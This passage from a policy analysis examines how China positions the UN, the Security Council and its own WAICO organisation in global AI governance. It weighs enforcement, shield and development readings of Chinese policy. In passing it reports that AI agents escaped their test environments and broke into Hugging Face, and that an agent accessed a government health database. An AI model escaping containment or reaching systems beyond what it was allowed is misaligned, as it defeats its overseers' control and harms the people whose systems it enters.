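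Much of this criticism concerns competition with the West more than with the UN. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* presents Li's original proposal as a counterweight to Western rule-making. Analysts cited by TNW place WAICO outside the European Union's AI Act and the G7's work on AI. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. WAICO could compete with all of these without weakening the UN's role.

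WAICO overlaps most clearly with the UN in capacity building. In Shanghai, Guterres promoted a UN capacity-building network, which more than 20 countries including China have joined, and said the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, according to Caixin. China could put its money and trainers into either system. It hosts WAICO, is by far the strongest AI power in it, and does not have to bargain with the United States there. If most of China's contributions went to WAICO, the UN would lose influence in the area where developing countries most want help.

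The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue cannot yet inspect developers or judge violations, so WAICO has not taken an enforcement role away from the UN. The charge that WAICO is a rival to the UN would be stronger if China opposed a UN agency on the grounds that WAICO already existed. An agreement between WAICO and the UN, with regular reports to the General Assembly, would support China's account that the two are not rivals.

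### If WAICO became China's main AI institution

Suppose China did most of its AI diplomacy through WAICO, and a developer in a member state trained a model far above an internationally agreed cap. WAICO, as currently described, would have no inspectors to discover the breach and no procedure for judging it. A member could raise the matter in the governing body, but nothing suggests that the developer's state would have to respond.

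Another government could still take the case to the Security Council, but its only evidence would be its own intelligence or a whistleblower's word. Wavering members would then have an easy reason not to act. China might never need its veto, because the sponsors might not find nine votes.

A Security Council decision on sanctions would bind WAICO's members like any other state, because Article 103 of the UN Charter places Charter obligations above those under any other treaty. In practice, members could still avoid sanctions if the Council lacked evidence against them. That evidence is already missing today, since no international agency inspects AI developers. WAICO would worsen this problem only if its existence discouraged governments from creating an agency to do so.

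WAICO could help most against criminal groups. Its members could warn one another about a group's attack, trace the computing services the group had rented and shut them down under their own laws. This would be close to the joint response that the Zhongjiao institute expects, and no government would have to accept a judgement against itself. A worldwide order to freeze the group's money would still have to come from the Security Council.

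A limit on the most advanced models would need both China and the United States, and Washington is unlikely to trust findings from an organisation that China hosts and the United States has not joined. Chinese scholars have at least considered cooperation. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from a Tsinghua University security centre, covers whether Americans see WAICO as a geopolitical instrument or a public good, and what the two countries might do together within it. The Zhongjiao institute considers cooperation still feasible in some areas, including joint governance of extremely dangerous AI, such as models that could help someone make biological weapons.

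Under its agreement, WAICO could admit the United States as an observer and set up a working group on dangerous models. The group might agree on tests, or on what governments should tell one another after an accident. It could not send inspectors to a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco unless China and the United States accepted a new obligation to let them in.

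## Three readings of China's preference

Whatever WAICO becomes, a penalty that binds every state would still have to come from the Security Council. Whether China would help to impose one depends partly on why it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance in the first place. There are three main explanations:

- On the enforcement reading, China takes the Council's authority over sanctions seriously and could vote to penalise someone who broke an AI rule.
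- On the shield reading, China likes the UN because it can veto the UN's penalties, whereas it cannot veto American export controls.
- On the development reading, China wants technology and a larger voice for developing countries, and has hardly considered enforcement.

No official or scholar seems to have argued any of these readings in full as a claim about Council action on AI. Chinese officials come closest with the development reading. Most of the shield reading comes from American and European analysts.

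### The enforcement reading

The argument for this reading is a reconstruction that combines Chinese officials' statements about sanctions in general with their statements about the dangers of AI.

1. Only the Council may lawfully impose sanctions on a state.
2. The Council has a duty to help with the dangers of AI.
3. Some of those dangers, such as misuse by terrorists and loss of human control, threaten every country, and no country can deal with them alone.
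4. China has the same vote and veto in the Council as the United States, so it can make sure that a measure is fair.
5. Therefore, if someone breaks an AI rule in a way that endangers others, the Council is the right body to act, and China could support it.

Chinese officials often repeat the first premise when the United States imposes sanctions. In June 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned nine people and entities from mainland China and Hong Kong for allegedly helping Iran to buy military supplies. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian objected that the Council had not authorised the measures, as Zhao reported in *China opposes US sanctions over Iran-related claims* (2026). During the North Korean crisis of August 2017, another ministry spokesperson, Hua Chunying, said that all sanctions on North Korea should fall within the Council's framework, and also urged everyone to carry out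 the existing ones thoroughly, according to The Diplomat (2017).

The second premise comes from Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, who told the Council in September 2025 that it was "duty-bound to assist in global AI governance", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Ma gave the Council a role, though possibly a modest one, since it could assist merely by holding debates.

In September 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, raised the 2023 Initiative's concern about terrorists and criminals misusing AI in the Security Council, and two months later he raised its concern about human control of AI, according to Xinhua. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts an actual loss of control in July 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI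 models.

The fourth premise has support from scholars of China's diplomacy. In the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *The United Nations in China's Foreign Policy* (2024), Courtney Fung described the UN as a place where China tries to tame American power. China worries that the United States will turn instead to NATO or to coalitions of willing states, an option China lacks. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that the Council is the only global security body in which China and the United States have equal standing. A Council that never acts would be less useful to China, so China has some reason to let it act.

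China has behaved this way on issues other than AI. In *China's Non-intervention Policy in UNSC Sanctions in the 21st Century*, Ren compares China's conduct over Libya, North Korea and Zimbabwe and finds that China is sceptical of coercion but open to certain sanctions. A paper from SIIS, a Shanghai think tank, attributes China's habit of abstaining to a wish to show discontent without halting the Council and to an awareness of its own limited power. The second reason has weakened as China has grown.

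China could even make Council measures work better. Cai (2024), a Chinese international lawyer at Fudan University, writes in *The UN Security Council* that a more powerful China can "both enable and disable" the Council. Cai's example of enabling is Sudan, which had refused UN peacekeepers in Darfur despite Western sanctions. It gave way after China, its largest economic partner, reportedly threatened to end Sudan's preferred trade status. China might have similar leverage over a government whose AI ran on Chinese equipment and models.

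Some supporters of a UN-centred system want more from it than debate. Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Council in July 2023 that the UN must play a central role in a framework for AI that ensures peace and security (Zeng, 2023, in *AI for the good of international peace and security*). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests that countries explore a UN platform with "stronger coordination and implementation capacity", although implementation can mean much less than sanctions.

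The argument is weakest where it moves from who may impose sanctions to whether anyone should. A state can believe that only the Council may impose sanctions without wanting it to impose more of them. According to Cai, China always suggests that the Council should be highly constrained in approving sanctions, because most of them target developing states. China has also been flexible about who may impose them. DW's *Is China secretly imposing unilateral sanctions?* (2023) reports that China had stepped up its own economic sanctions over the previous five years.

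An AI case would also require China to accept a broad reading of the Charter. The Council would have to find that training an oversized model, perhaps in a guarded data centre that had harmed nobody, was a threat to the peace. Cai says that China disfavours broad readings that allow more intervention. Foot (2026), in *Beijing’s Perspectives on a UN-Centred Global Order*, similarly concludes from Foreign Minister Wang Yi's speech at the Council in May 2026 that China wants to narrow the Council's agenda and return it to traditional security between states.

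The Security Council's response to cyber-attacks is a discouraging precedent. Cai notes that the Council has done almost nothing about them, although the Secretary-General urged it to act. Larissa van den Herik, writing in the same volume, blames the five permanent members, which are also the most prominent cyber powers. Two of the five, China and the United States, are now the leading AI powers.

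The American veto removes much of what China would gain from Council enforcement. Many of the foreign systems that could most endanger China come from American companies, and the United States could block any measure against them and shows little interest in allowing one. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. Council enforcement would therefore be useful to China mainly against terrorists, criminals and states without a powerful ally.

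### The shield reading

Critics of China's diplomacy start from what the Council cannot do to a permanent member. Put together, their argument runs as follows.

1. Any sanctions that the UN ordered for breaking an AI rule would have to pass the Council, where China can veto them.
2. China uses its veto to protect governments from outside interference, and would do the same for itself, its companies and its partners.
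3. The measures that hurt Chinese AI most, above all American export controls on chips, do not go through the UN, so China cannot block them.
4. The more widely governments accept the UN as the proper place for AI rules, the less legitimate those outside measures look.
5. Therefore UN-centred governance lets China help write rules that reach other countries, while China and its partners stay safe from penalties.

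*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on AI governance, makes the first point about nuclear weapons. It warns that states with a veto "can shield themselves or allies from referral and sanctions". The paper is right about sanctions, but a Council veto cannot stop the IAEA's board from referring a case. In April 2026, according to the UN, the American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, also accused the states that had vetoed the Hormuz draft of choosing to "shield" Iran.

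China's record gives the second premise some support. By 2020 China had cast 16 vetoes, 13 of them with Russia. Brookings (2020) found that the jointly vetoed drafts condemned a government's behaviour and raised human rights concerns. An AI violation would be closer to a breach of an arms treaty, so these votes are an imperfect guide to how China would vote on one.

Laura Caroli and Matt Mande argue for the third and fourth premises in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. They write that China's Communist Party sees UN-based governance as a chance to "blunt U.S. leadership in AI". Their main evidence is Ma's speech to the Council in September 2025. Ma condemned "high fences around a small yard", a clear reference to American export controls, and asked instead for standards that countries had agreed by consensus, which would dilute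 American influence.

Other analysts describe the kind of UN that China wants. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that China is spreading a state-centred view of AI through the UN, which it "increasingly believes it can control". Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that, in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, China worked with developing countries to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference. A columnist in Semafor's *Xi's bid to remake global governance* calls the strategy both defensive and offensive, since it protects China's political system and challenges America's place at the centre of world affairs. Foot's account supports the shield reading most directly. Foot writes that China wants a UN that protects governments from "UN-authorised interference in domestic affairs", which would include interference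 that the Council had approved.

The idea that China would veto AI enforcement is an inference from its general aims. Foot was not writing about AI enforcement, and neither Basu nor CSIS discusses how China would vote on a violation.

Another problem with this reading is that the veto protects American developers just as much as Chinese ones, so it gives China no advantage over its main rival. The veto also gives China no reason to prefer UN rules to no rules, because without UN rules there would be no UN penalties to veto. A government that only wanted to avoid punishment could reject global AI governance altogether, as the United States has done.

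The shield reading therefore depends less on the veto than on the claim about legitimacy. China gains if other governments come to see chip controls and coalition rules as improper because the UN did not approve them. That gain is limited because the United States does not need UN approval to restrict its own exports, and because China's influence at the UN is more uneven than Basu's remark about control suggests. Foot and Haug's *Towards a UN with Chinese characteristics* finds that this influence "differs significantly across issue areas".

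China is not alone in preferring the UN, either. At the Council's meeting on AI in September 2026, Xinhua reported, the foreign minister of France, which also has a veto, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN framework and strengthen safeguards. Even people who want very strict limits on AI expect the great powers to insist on a veto. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let both the United States and China block decisions, and it expects permanent members to join only if the treaty serves their interests. So a government could keep its veto and still want the rules to work.

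China's defenders offer another explanation for its vetoes. In 2011 China abstained on a resolution that allowed "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya. A NATO-led coalition then launched airstrikes, and Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, fell from power. Cai says China learned not to leave loopholes that Western powers could use to justify intervention, and that this lesson affected its later vetoes on Syria, where it had no substantial interests of its own. According to China Daily (2026), Fu defended the Hormuz veto in similar terms, telling the General Assembly that Council decisions must not lend legitimacy to unauthorised military operations. If China mainly fears war and regime change, it might not veto an order to stop selling chips to one developer.

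The Hormuz vote weakens this defence. The Lowy Institute notes that the draft no longer authorised force or contained binding enforcement by the time of the vote, because China and Russia had insisted on removing both. UN News reported that eleven members voted for the draft, but China still vetoed it. Careful drafting might therefore not be enough to win China's consent in an AI case that involved a partner.

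China has a reason to use its veto sparingly, since each veto damages a body from which it draws status. Fung calls China "a very cautious veto player" that averaged about two vetoes a decade for its first four decades in the Council, before the war in Syria. The risk of such damage might persuade China to abstain when a distant state broke an AI rule, but it would probably not persuade China to accept sanctions on one of its own leading companies.

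### Different votes for different violators

The enforcement and shield readings contradict each other only if China has to treat every violator the same way. In the earlier example of a broken training cap, the violator might be a criminal group, a developer in a small state or a company in Shenzhen.

China could vote for sanctions on the criminal group, which would fit the enforcement reading, and veto sanctions on the Chinese company, which would fit the shield reading. It could also abstain on sanctions on the small state's developer, and Libya offers a precedent for that. Good Authority reports that pressure from other UN members moved China in 2011 to support sending Gaddafi's case to the International Criminal Court. Cai writes that the Arab League's support for a no-fly zone was one reason China let the Libya resolution pass.

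Wuthnow's book on China in the Council covers a similar range of cases, from debates about pressure on North Korea and Iran to China's vote against action on political repression in Burma. The United States might well vote the same way if the company were in California instead of Shenzhen.

The two readings together are probably more realistic than either alone, but they are harder to disprove, because a vote for sanctions and a veto would both fit. To make a useful forecast, someone who holds both has to say in advance which violators China would protect. That is easy to predict for China's own companies but much harder for a partner government that uses Chinese AI, because China would have to weigh its interest in that government against the drawbacks of another veto.

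### The development reading

Chinese officials describe their preference quite differently, and mostly without mentioning penalties. Their argument goes like this.

1. Every country, whatever its size or wealth, has an equal right to develop AI and to take part in governing it.
2. AI is the common wealth of humanity, but it is in danger of becoming a game for rich countries.
3. The UN gives every country a seat, so it should be the main channel for AI governance.
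4. What developing countries need from it is training, access to technology, common standards and a stronger voice.
5. Therefore supporting the UN means widening access and representation.

The officials say no more than this, so analysts who favour this reading again have to infer that China is giving little thought to Council enforcement.

Ma's speech at the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI fits the argument at almost every point. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) begins with sovereign equality and says that AI governance cannot become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". Ma supports the rule of international law but does not mention inspections or sanctions. Ma refers to China's permanent seat on the Security Council only to introduce what China offers the world, such as training programmes and help with healthcare and disaster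 warning.

Other official texts follow the same pattern. *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026) connects AI with the UN's 2030 development goals. *From solo to symphony* (China Today, 2026), a commentary on Xi's speech in Shanghai, gives far more space to village doctors and Kenyan farmers than to the control of dangerous systems.

China has backed this agenda with diplomatic work. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that in July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Basu adds that China and Zambia lead a group of 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes the same cause. The Diplomat (2025) notes that China is the only permanent member that also works with the Group of 77, the alliance of developing countries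 at the UN. China can therefore find many sympathetic countries in the General Assembly, where the United States has no veto.

One objection is that China's support for development is hard to separate from its self-interest. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reports that Fu told the Council in December 2024 that discriminatory barriers harmed developing countries in particular. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he defended the right of all countries to use technology for peaceful purposes and criticised "technological barriers". American chip controls are aimed above all at China, which would gain a great deal if such barriers were lifted.

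Basu accepts that training and technology benefit poorer countries, but treats them as part of a bid for power. In Basu's account, spreading Chinese technology increases China's material power, while China's UN diplomacy makes its state-centred approach look legitimate. Someone who holds the shield reading could therefore accept every premise of the development argument and still see it as a means to another end.

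Basu also doubted, in May 2026, that developing countries had accepted China's programme, because they had not backed the new institutions it proposed. That reason was out of date two months later, when the WAICO agreement was signed. The broader doubt still holds, because governments may join for the training without sharing China's views on sovereignty or the Council.

China does give the Council some attention when it discusses AI. Ma gave the Council a duty to assist, and Fu has spoken about AI there several times, but these speeches committed China to very little. For example, the Council held no vote at its AI briefings in July 2023 and December 2024, so China could use them to talk about access to technology without having to decide what should happen to a violator.

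A more serious problem is that the development reading does not predict how China would vote on enforcement. It may well be the best explanation of what China says now. But a government that has not thought much about enforcement will have to do so quickly once an agency reports a violation, and China's support for training programmes would not settle whether it votes for an enforcement measure, abstains or vetoes it.

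### Four questions that separate the readings

The three readings fit many of the same speeches, so more speeches like these will not show which reading is right. The readings lead to different expectations on four points.

1. Which UN body does China mean? If it wants the General Assembly and its new AI bodies to do most of the work, the development reading gains. A request for the Council to handle AI violations would count against that reading, but it would fit both of the others, because the Council is where China could either impose penalties or block them. "The UN" cannot simply be shorthand for the Council. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center notes that UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

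2. How does China vote when an agency refers a violation? Votes against terrorists or unfriendly states reveal little, since the enforcement and shield readings both allow for them. The informative cases are those in which the accused government is China's partner and the evidence comes from inspectors, not from a rival's intelligence service. Support for penalties in such a case would be strong evidence for the enforcement reading. Repeated vetoes would favour the shield reading, particularly if the draft did not threaten force.

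3. Would China accept limits on itself? On the shield reading, China wants rules that reach others and would resist foreign inspectors in its own laboratories. If it accepted binding limits and intrusive checks, that reading would lose much of its force, even if China kept its veto over sanctions. Refusal would be less informative. The United States might refuse too, and so might a government concerned mainly with development.

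4. Would China accept a weaker veto? A promise not to use it when inspectors had confirmed a serious AI violation would be very hard to square with the shield reading. But a refusal would not refute the enforcement reading. After Libya, a government that sincerely supported sanctions might still want to keep the power to stop a resolution that others could stretch into permission for war.

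## Which UN body does China want to deal with AI?

China calls the UN the main channel for AI governance without saying which part of the UN it means. It discusses AI in both the Security Council, where it has a veto, and the General Assembly, where no state has one. It has taken its concrete proposals to the Assembly. In its reported speeches to the Council, it has not called for penalties for breaking AI rules.

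### What China has said in the Council

The table lists China's main interventions on AI in the Council. "Discussion" means that China used the Council to talk about AI and, as far as published accounts show, gave it no further task.

| Date | Occasion or speaker | Role for the Council |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Informal meeting on new technologies, hosted by China | Discussion |
| July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun | Study of AI in conflicts |
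| December 2024 | Ambassador Fu Cong | Discussion |
| September 2025 | Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu | Assistance with AI governance |
| 23 September 2026 | Fu Cong | Discussion |
| 24 November 2026 | Fu Cong | Discussion |

China hosted the 2021 meeting while it held the Council's rotating presidency. The meeting followed the Arria formula, under which members gather outside the formal agenda, often with invited experts, and take no decisions. At the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zhang said that the 2021 meeting had brought technologies such as AI to the Council's attention for the first time. China is unlikely to have wanted to keep AI out of the Council, since it called the 2021 meeting and later claimed credit for it.

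The United Kingdom convened that 2023 meeting, the Council's first formal debate on AI. Zhang set out five principles, covering ethics, safety, fairness, openness and peaceful use, and gave the Council a task only under the last. He said it "could conduct in-depth studies" of how AI affects conflicts and take measures to "enrich the toolkit" of the UN for peace. He probably meant software for peacekeepers and mediators, since Secretary-General António Guterres had just described how the UN uses AI to monitor ceasefires. Zhang left it to the "international community" to write principles, with the UN as coordinator. He also recalled that China wanted an international mechanism with "universal participation", which the Council, with its fifteen members, does not have.

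Two of Zhang's remarks could support a stronger role. He said that misuse of AI by terrorists or extremists would pose "a significant threat to international peace and security". This wording is close to the finding that Article 39 requires before any sanctions. He also wanted humankind to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". But he did not say who should press it, and he wanted each country to govern AI according to its national conditions.

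Zhang also did not take up a modest proposal to give the Council regular work on AI. Yi Zeng, the Chinese scientist who briefed the meeting in a personal capacity, suggested that the Council consider a working group of experts on near-term and long-term risks. Zhang thanked Zeng for his insights but did not mention the group, even though China could easily have backed an idea that came from one of its own scientists and carried no threat of sanctions.

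Fu, who succeeded Zhang, told a Council briefing on scientific developments in October 2024 that new technology brought challenges to international peace as well as opportunities. At the AI briefing that December, he said that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, China Daily reports. He was aiming at the United States and its allies, since he then attacked barriers based on ideology. Taken literally, though, his objection would also apply to rules written by the Council's fifteen members. At the same briefing, Guterres looked mainly to the Assembly. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), he urged states to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue quickly, and asked Council members to lead by example and keep competition over technology from endangering peace.

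Ma's speech of September 2025 went furthest towards giving the Council a role. Besides a duty to assist in AI governance, Ma said that the Council should "manage non-traditional security risks", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs summary *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Chinese diplomats use "non-traditional security" for dangers other than war between states, such as terrorism and cyber-attacks. Managing these risks would give the Council more responsibility than assisting others who lead. The remark also fits poorly with Foot's conclusion that China wants to return the Council to traditional security. However, it is only half a sentence in the summary, and no Chinese proposal has followed from it. The next day Ma welcomed the Assembly's new Dialogue and Panel as "important platforms" and a significant step forward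 in AI governance.

In September 2026 China had a much better opportunity to ask for more. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and the Council was holding its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to Xinhua, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address dangers that arise within AI systems as well as dangers from their use. He also wanted states to agree soon on a global framework with broad support, to help protect international peace. Xinhua's account mentions no role for the Council in building or enforcing that framework. Fu did promote WAICO, which he invited more countries to join.

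Fu also presented American technology policy as a security problem. He argued that exclusive "small circles" would split technical standards and leave countries with incompatible systems, which would endanger everyone. That argument makes export controls a matter for the Council, although an American veto would stop the Council from acting against them.

In November 2026 Fu spoke again about human control of AI and access to technology, and his reported remarks still included no request for Security Council action.

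### How other governments see the Council's role

Few other governments are asking for enforcement, which makes China's silence on it less revealing. The permanent members also disagree about whether the Security Council should deal with AI at all.

In July 2023 the United States was more open to Security Council action than China. Its delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, welcomed further discussion of "when and how to take action" against governments or armed groups that misused AI, according to the UN Security Council record. The Trump administration has since reversed this position. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS traces this view to the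 administration's AI Action Plan, in which the administration complains of burdensome regulation and growing Chinese influence in such bodies. The administration would rather set standards in practice, by getting other countries to use American technology.

A year later, Kratsios warned the Council against a drift toward global governance. He also argued, according to Xinhua, that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI development. American opposition therefore extends to both the Assembly and the Council, so China could move the subject from one to the other without satisfying the United States.

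Russia has objected on different grounds. In July 2023 its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council should discuss AI and preferred to leave the subject to specialised forums. Xinhua reports that in September 2026 another Russian diplomat told the Council that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus. If every state sets its own controls, the Council has no common rule to enforce. Russia could also veto a measure that China let through.

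Brazil made the fullest case for the Assembly in 2023. Its ambassador argued that companies had developed AI mostly for civilian use, so it was too early to treat it mainly as a question of peace and security. The ambassador added that AI affects every part of life and that only a wide range of countries could make sense of it, so the Assembly, where all states sit, was the best place for "a structured, long-term discussion". Brazil still wanted the Council to stay "vigilant and ready to respond" to incidents, a more active role than Zhang gave it at the same meeting. Switzerland proposed a similar division, in which the Council would watch for threats, guided by the legal framework that emerged from the Assembly.

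The boldest requests came from smaller European states. In September 2025 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said that the Security Council could lead in writing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against humans, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged the Council to govern AI as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons. Nawrocki's proposal concerned weapons and war, so it would not cover a company that trained too large a model.

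At the same meeting, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio said that states need agreements they can verify when they do not trust one another, but that verifying limits on AI still requires technical advances (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, transcript).

On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, which recognised AI's potential for peace and the risks of irresponsible use. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, Slovenia initiated the statement as its two-year Council term ended. China did not join, but neither did ten other Council members, including Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Slovenia may never have asked them. China's absence is therefore not good evidence of opposition.

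France made a more substantial argument when it chaired the September 2026 meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the most advanced AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because AI gives more people access to expertise that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, especially in cyber, biological and chemical work. The argument builds on resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004 and which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. If an AI model made such weapons much easier to build, the Council could act without interpreting the Charter much more broadly.

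China should find this part of the French case easy to accept, because it has warned about terrorists misusing AI since at least 2023. The argument is much weaker for a company that breaks a training limit without helping anyone build a weapon. The veto would also remain an obstacle. On the day of the French meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If Australia had asked the Council for binding measures against OpenAI, the United States could have vetoed them.

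The four outside speakers at that meeting asked mainly for better information. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for rapid incident reporting and secure channels for warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents had done. A Council committed to enforcement would need this kind of information, but none of the four is reported to have asked for sanctions.

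Two Chinese companies might have given the Council their own view. Citing Reuters, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported before the meeting that both were expected to brief it. Xinhua's later reports named no Chinese company among the speakers.

### China's work in the General Assembly

Besides speaking in the General Assembly, China sponsored the Assembly's July 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building, which followed an American resolution in March on safe and trustworthy AI. Each country supported the other's resolution, and neither text provides for penalties. In December 2024, Guterres told the Security Council that the two resolutions had promoted cooperation and capacity-building.

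China and Zambia lead the Group of Friends, an alliance that promotes AI training. According to Fudan University, one of its events drew more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations, including the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. Fu said there that the group worked through practical projects. In May 2026 he told its members that global governance had to keep pace with AI, and linked this to the UN's development goals. The group gives China a steady audience of developing countries, but the group has no authority over them.

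The Assembly's two permanent AI bodies are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other participants. Guterres said in September 2025 that they would connect science with policy and give every country "a seat at the table". The Arms Control Association reports that the Dialogue's launch that month covered the economic, social and scientific effects of AI but not its military uses. This agenda was narrower than the Council's and suited China's emphasis on development.

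The Panel has nevertheless become useful to the Council. As the Assembly's session opened in September 2026, the Panel published a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio, by then the Panel's co-chair, briefed the Council days later. The Center on International Cooperation does not describe this as a formal referral, but the episode shows how experts appointed through the Assembly could give the Council evidence that did not come from a rival's intelligence service.

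China also discusses military AI, the AI issue closest to the Security Council's usual work, in forums open to more states than the Council. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, set out China's proposals at UN informal exchanges on military AI, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Shen called military use of AI an irreversible trend and said responsible use mattered for everyone's security.

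Many other countries also discuss AI in the Assembly. In the general debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. If China wants to lead developing countries on AI, it can reach far more of them there than in the Council.

### The contested vote of November 2026

The Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus, but by late November 2026 its members were divided over a Russian draft about the two bodies. The Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every UN member, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57.

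Reports differ on the number of abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing a UN press release. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI gives 42 in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), based on the Russian deputy ambassador's account. EconoTimes also gives 47 abstentions for a trade resolution that the committee approved in the same session, so the figure for one vote may have been repeated for the other by mistake. The draft passed comfortably on either count.

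The draft supports the Panel and the Dialogue, and affirms a central coordinating role for the UN. It also backs technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft has thirteen points and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The draft excludes military uses. It also warns against letting AI remain the privilege of a few states or companies, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026).

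Western governments gave several reasons for opposing the draft. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies, and Russia acknowledged in the negotiations that some states thought the draft paid too much attention to open-source software. The European Union, represented by Ireland, objected that the text strayed from a commitment made earlier and was an attempt to steer a separate UN process on digital policy whose talks had hardly started. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Russia replied that it had removed the most disputed passages and had not meant to divide member states.

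EconoTimes, RAPSI and Sputnik do not report China's vote. It probably voted in favour, because the draft repeats much of what China has asked for. Kommersant does not list China among the co-sponsors, which were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. A vote in favour would have conflicted somewhat with China's principle that states should make AI rules by consensus, because a majority overrode a large minority.

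Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, abstained, saying that nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Mexico supported the draft but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. So even governments that sympathise with the development agenda do not automatically support a text that resembles China's.

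The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. The committee's vote shows that the Assembly can offer China a platform where the United States can lose. It also suggests that a binding limit would be hard to achieve there, since the 79 states in favour were fewer than half of the UN's members and the leading AI power voted against.

### What happened when climate change reached the Council

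The nearest comparison is climate change, where governments also disagreed about whether the Council should deal with a problem that other parts of the UN already handled. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger put forward a draft resolution that would have made climate-related risks a regular part of the Council's work on preventing conflict. It contained no sanctions. Twelve members voted for it, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. Russia's veto defeated the draft.

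China regarded climate change as mainly a question of development. It called the UN climate convention the "main channel" for international action, the same phrase it now uses for the UN's work on AI. That channel was a negotiating process open to all states, and the Council was at most a supplement to it. If the phrase means something similar for AI, China has the Assembly and its new bodies in mind more than the Council.

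The comparison is limited because the climate convention was almost thirty years old by 2021 and had its own annual conferences, whereas AI has no such treaty. China has also been friendlier to discussing AI in the Council. It hosted the meeting on new technologies in 2021, the same year it declined to support the climate draft, and Ma later said that the Council had a duty to help with AI. China might therefore accept a mild AI resolution that asked for studies or regular briefings. Such a resolution could also pass if China abstained, provided that Russia and the United States did not veto it.

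The climate case is a weaker guide on sanctions. The Irish draft named no violator, and a government can oppose giving the Council responsibility for a whole subject while still agreeing that one dangerous act threatens the peace. An AI-assisted biological attack would be easier to treat as such a threat than a gradual rise in temperatures.

### Writing the rules and enforcing them

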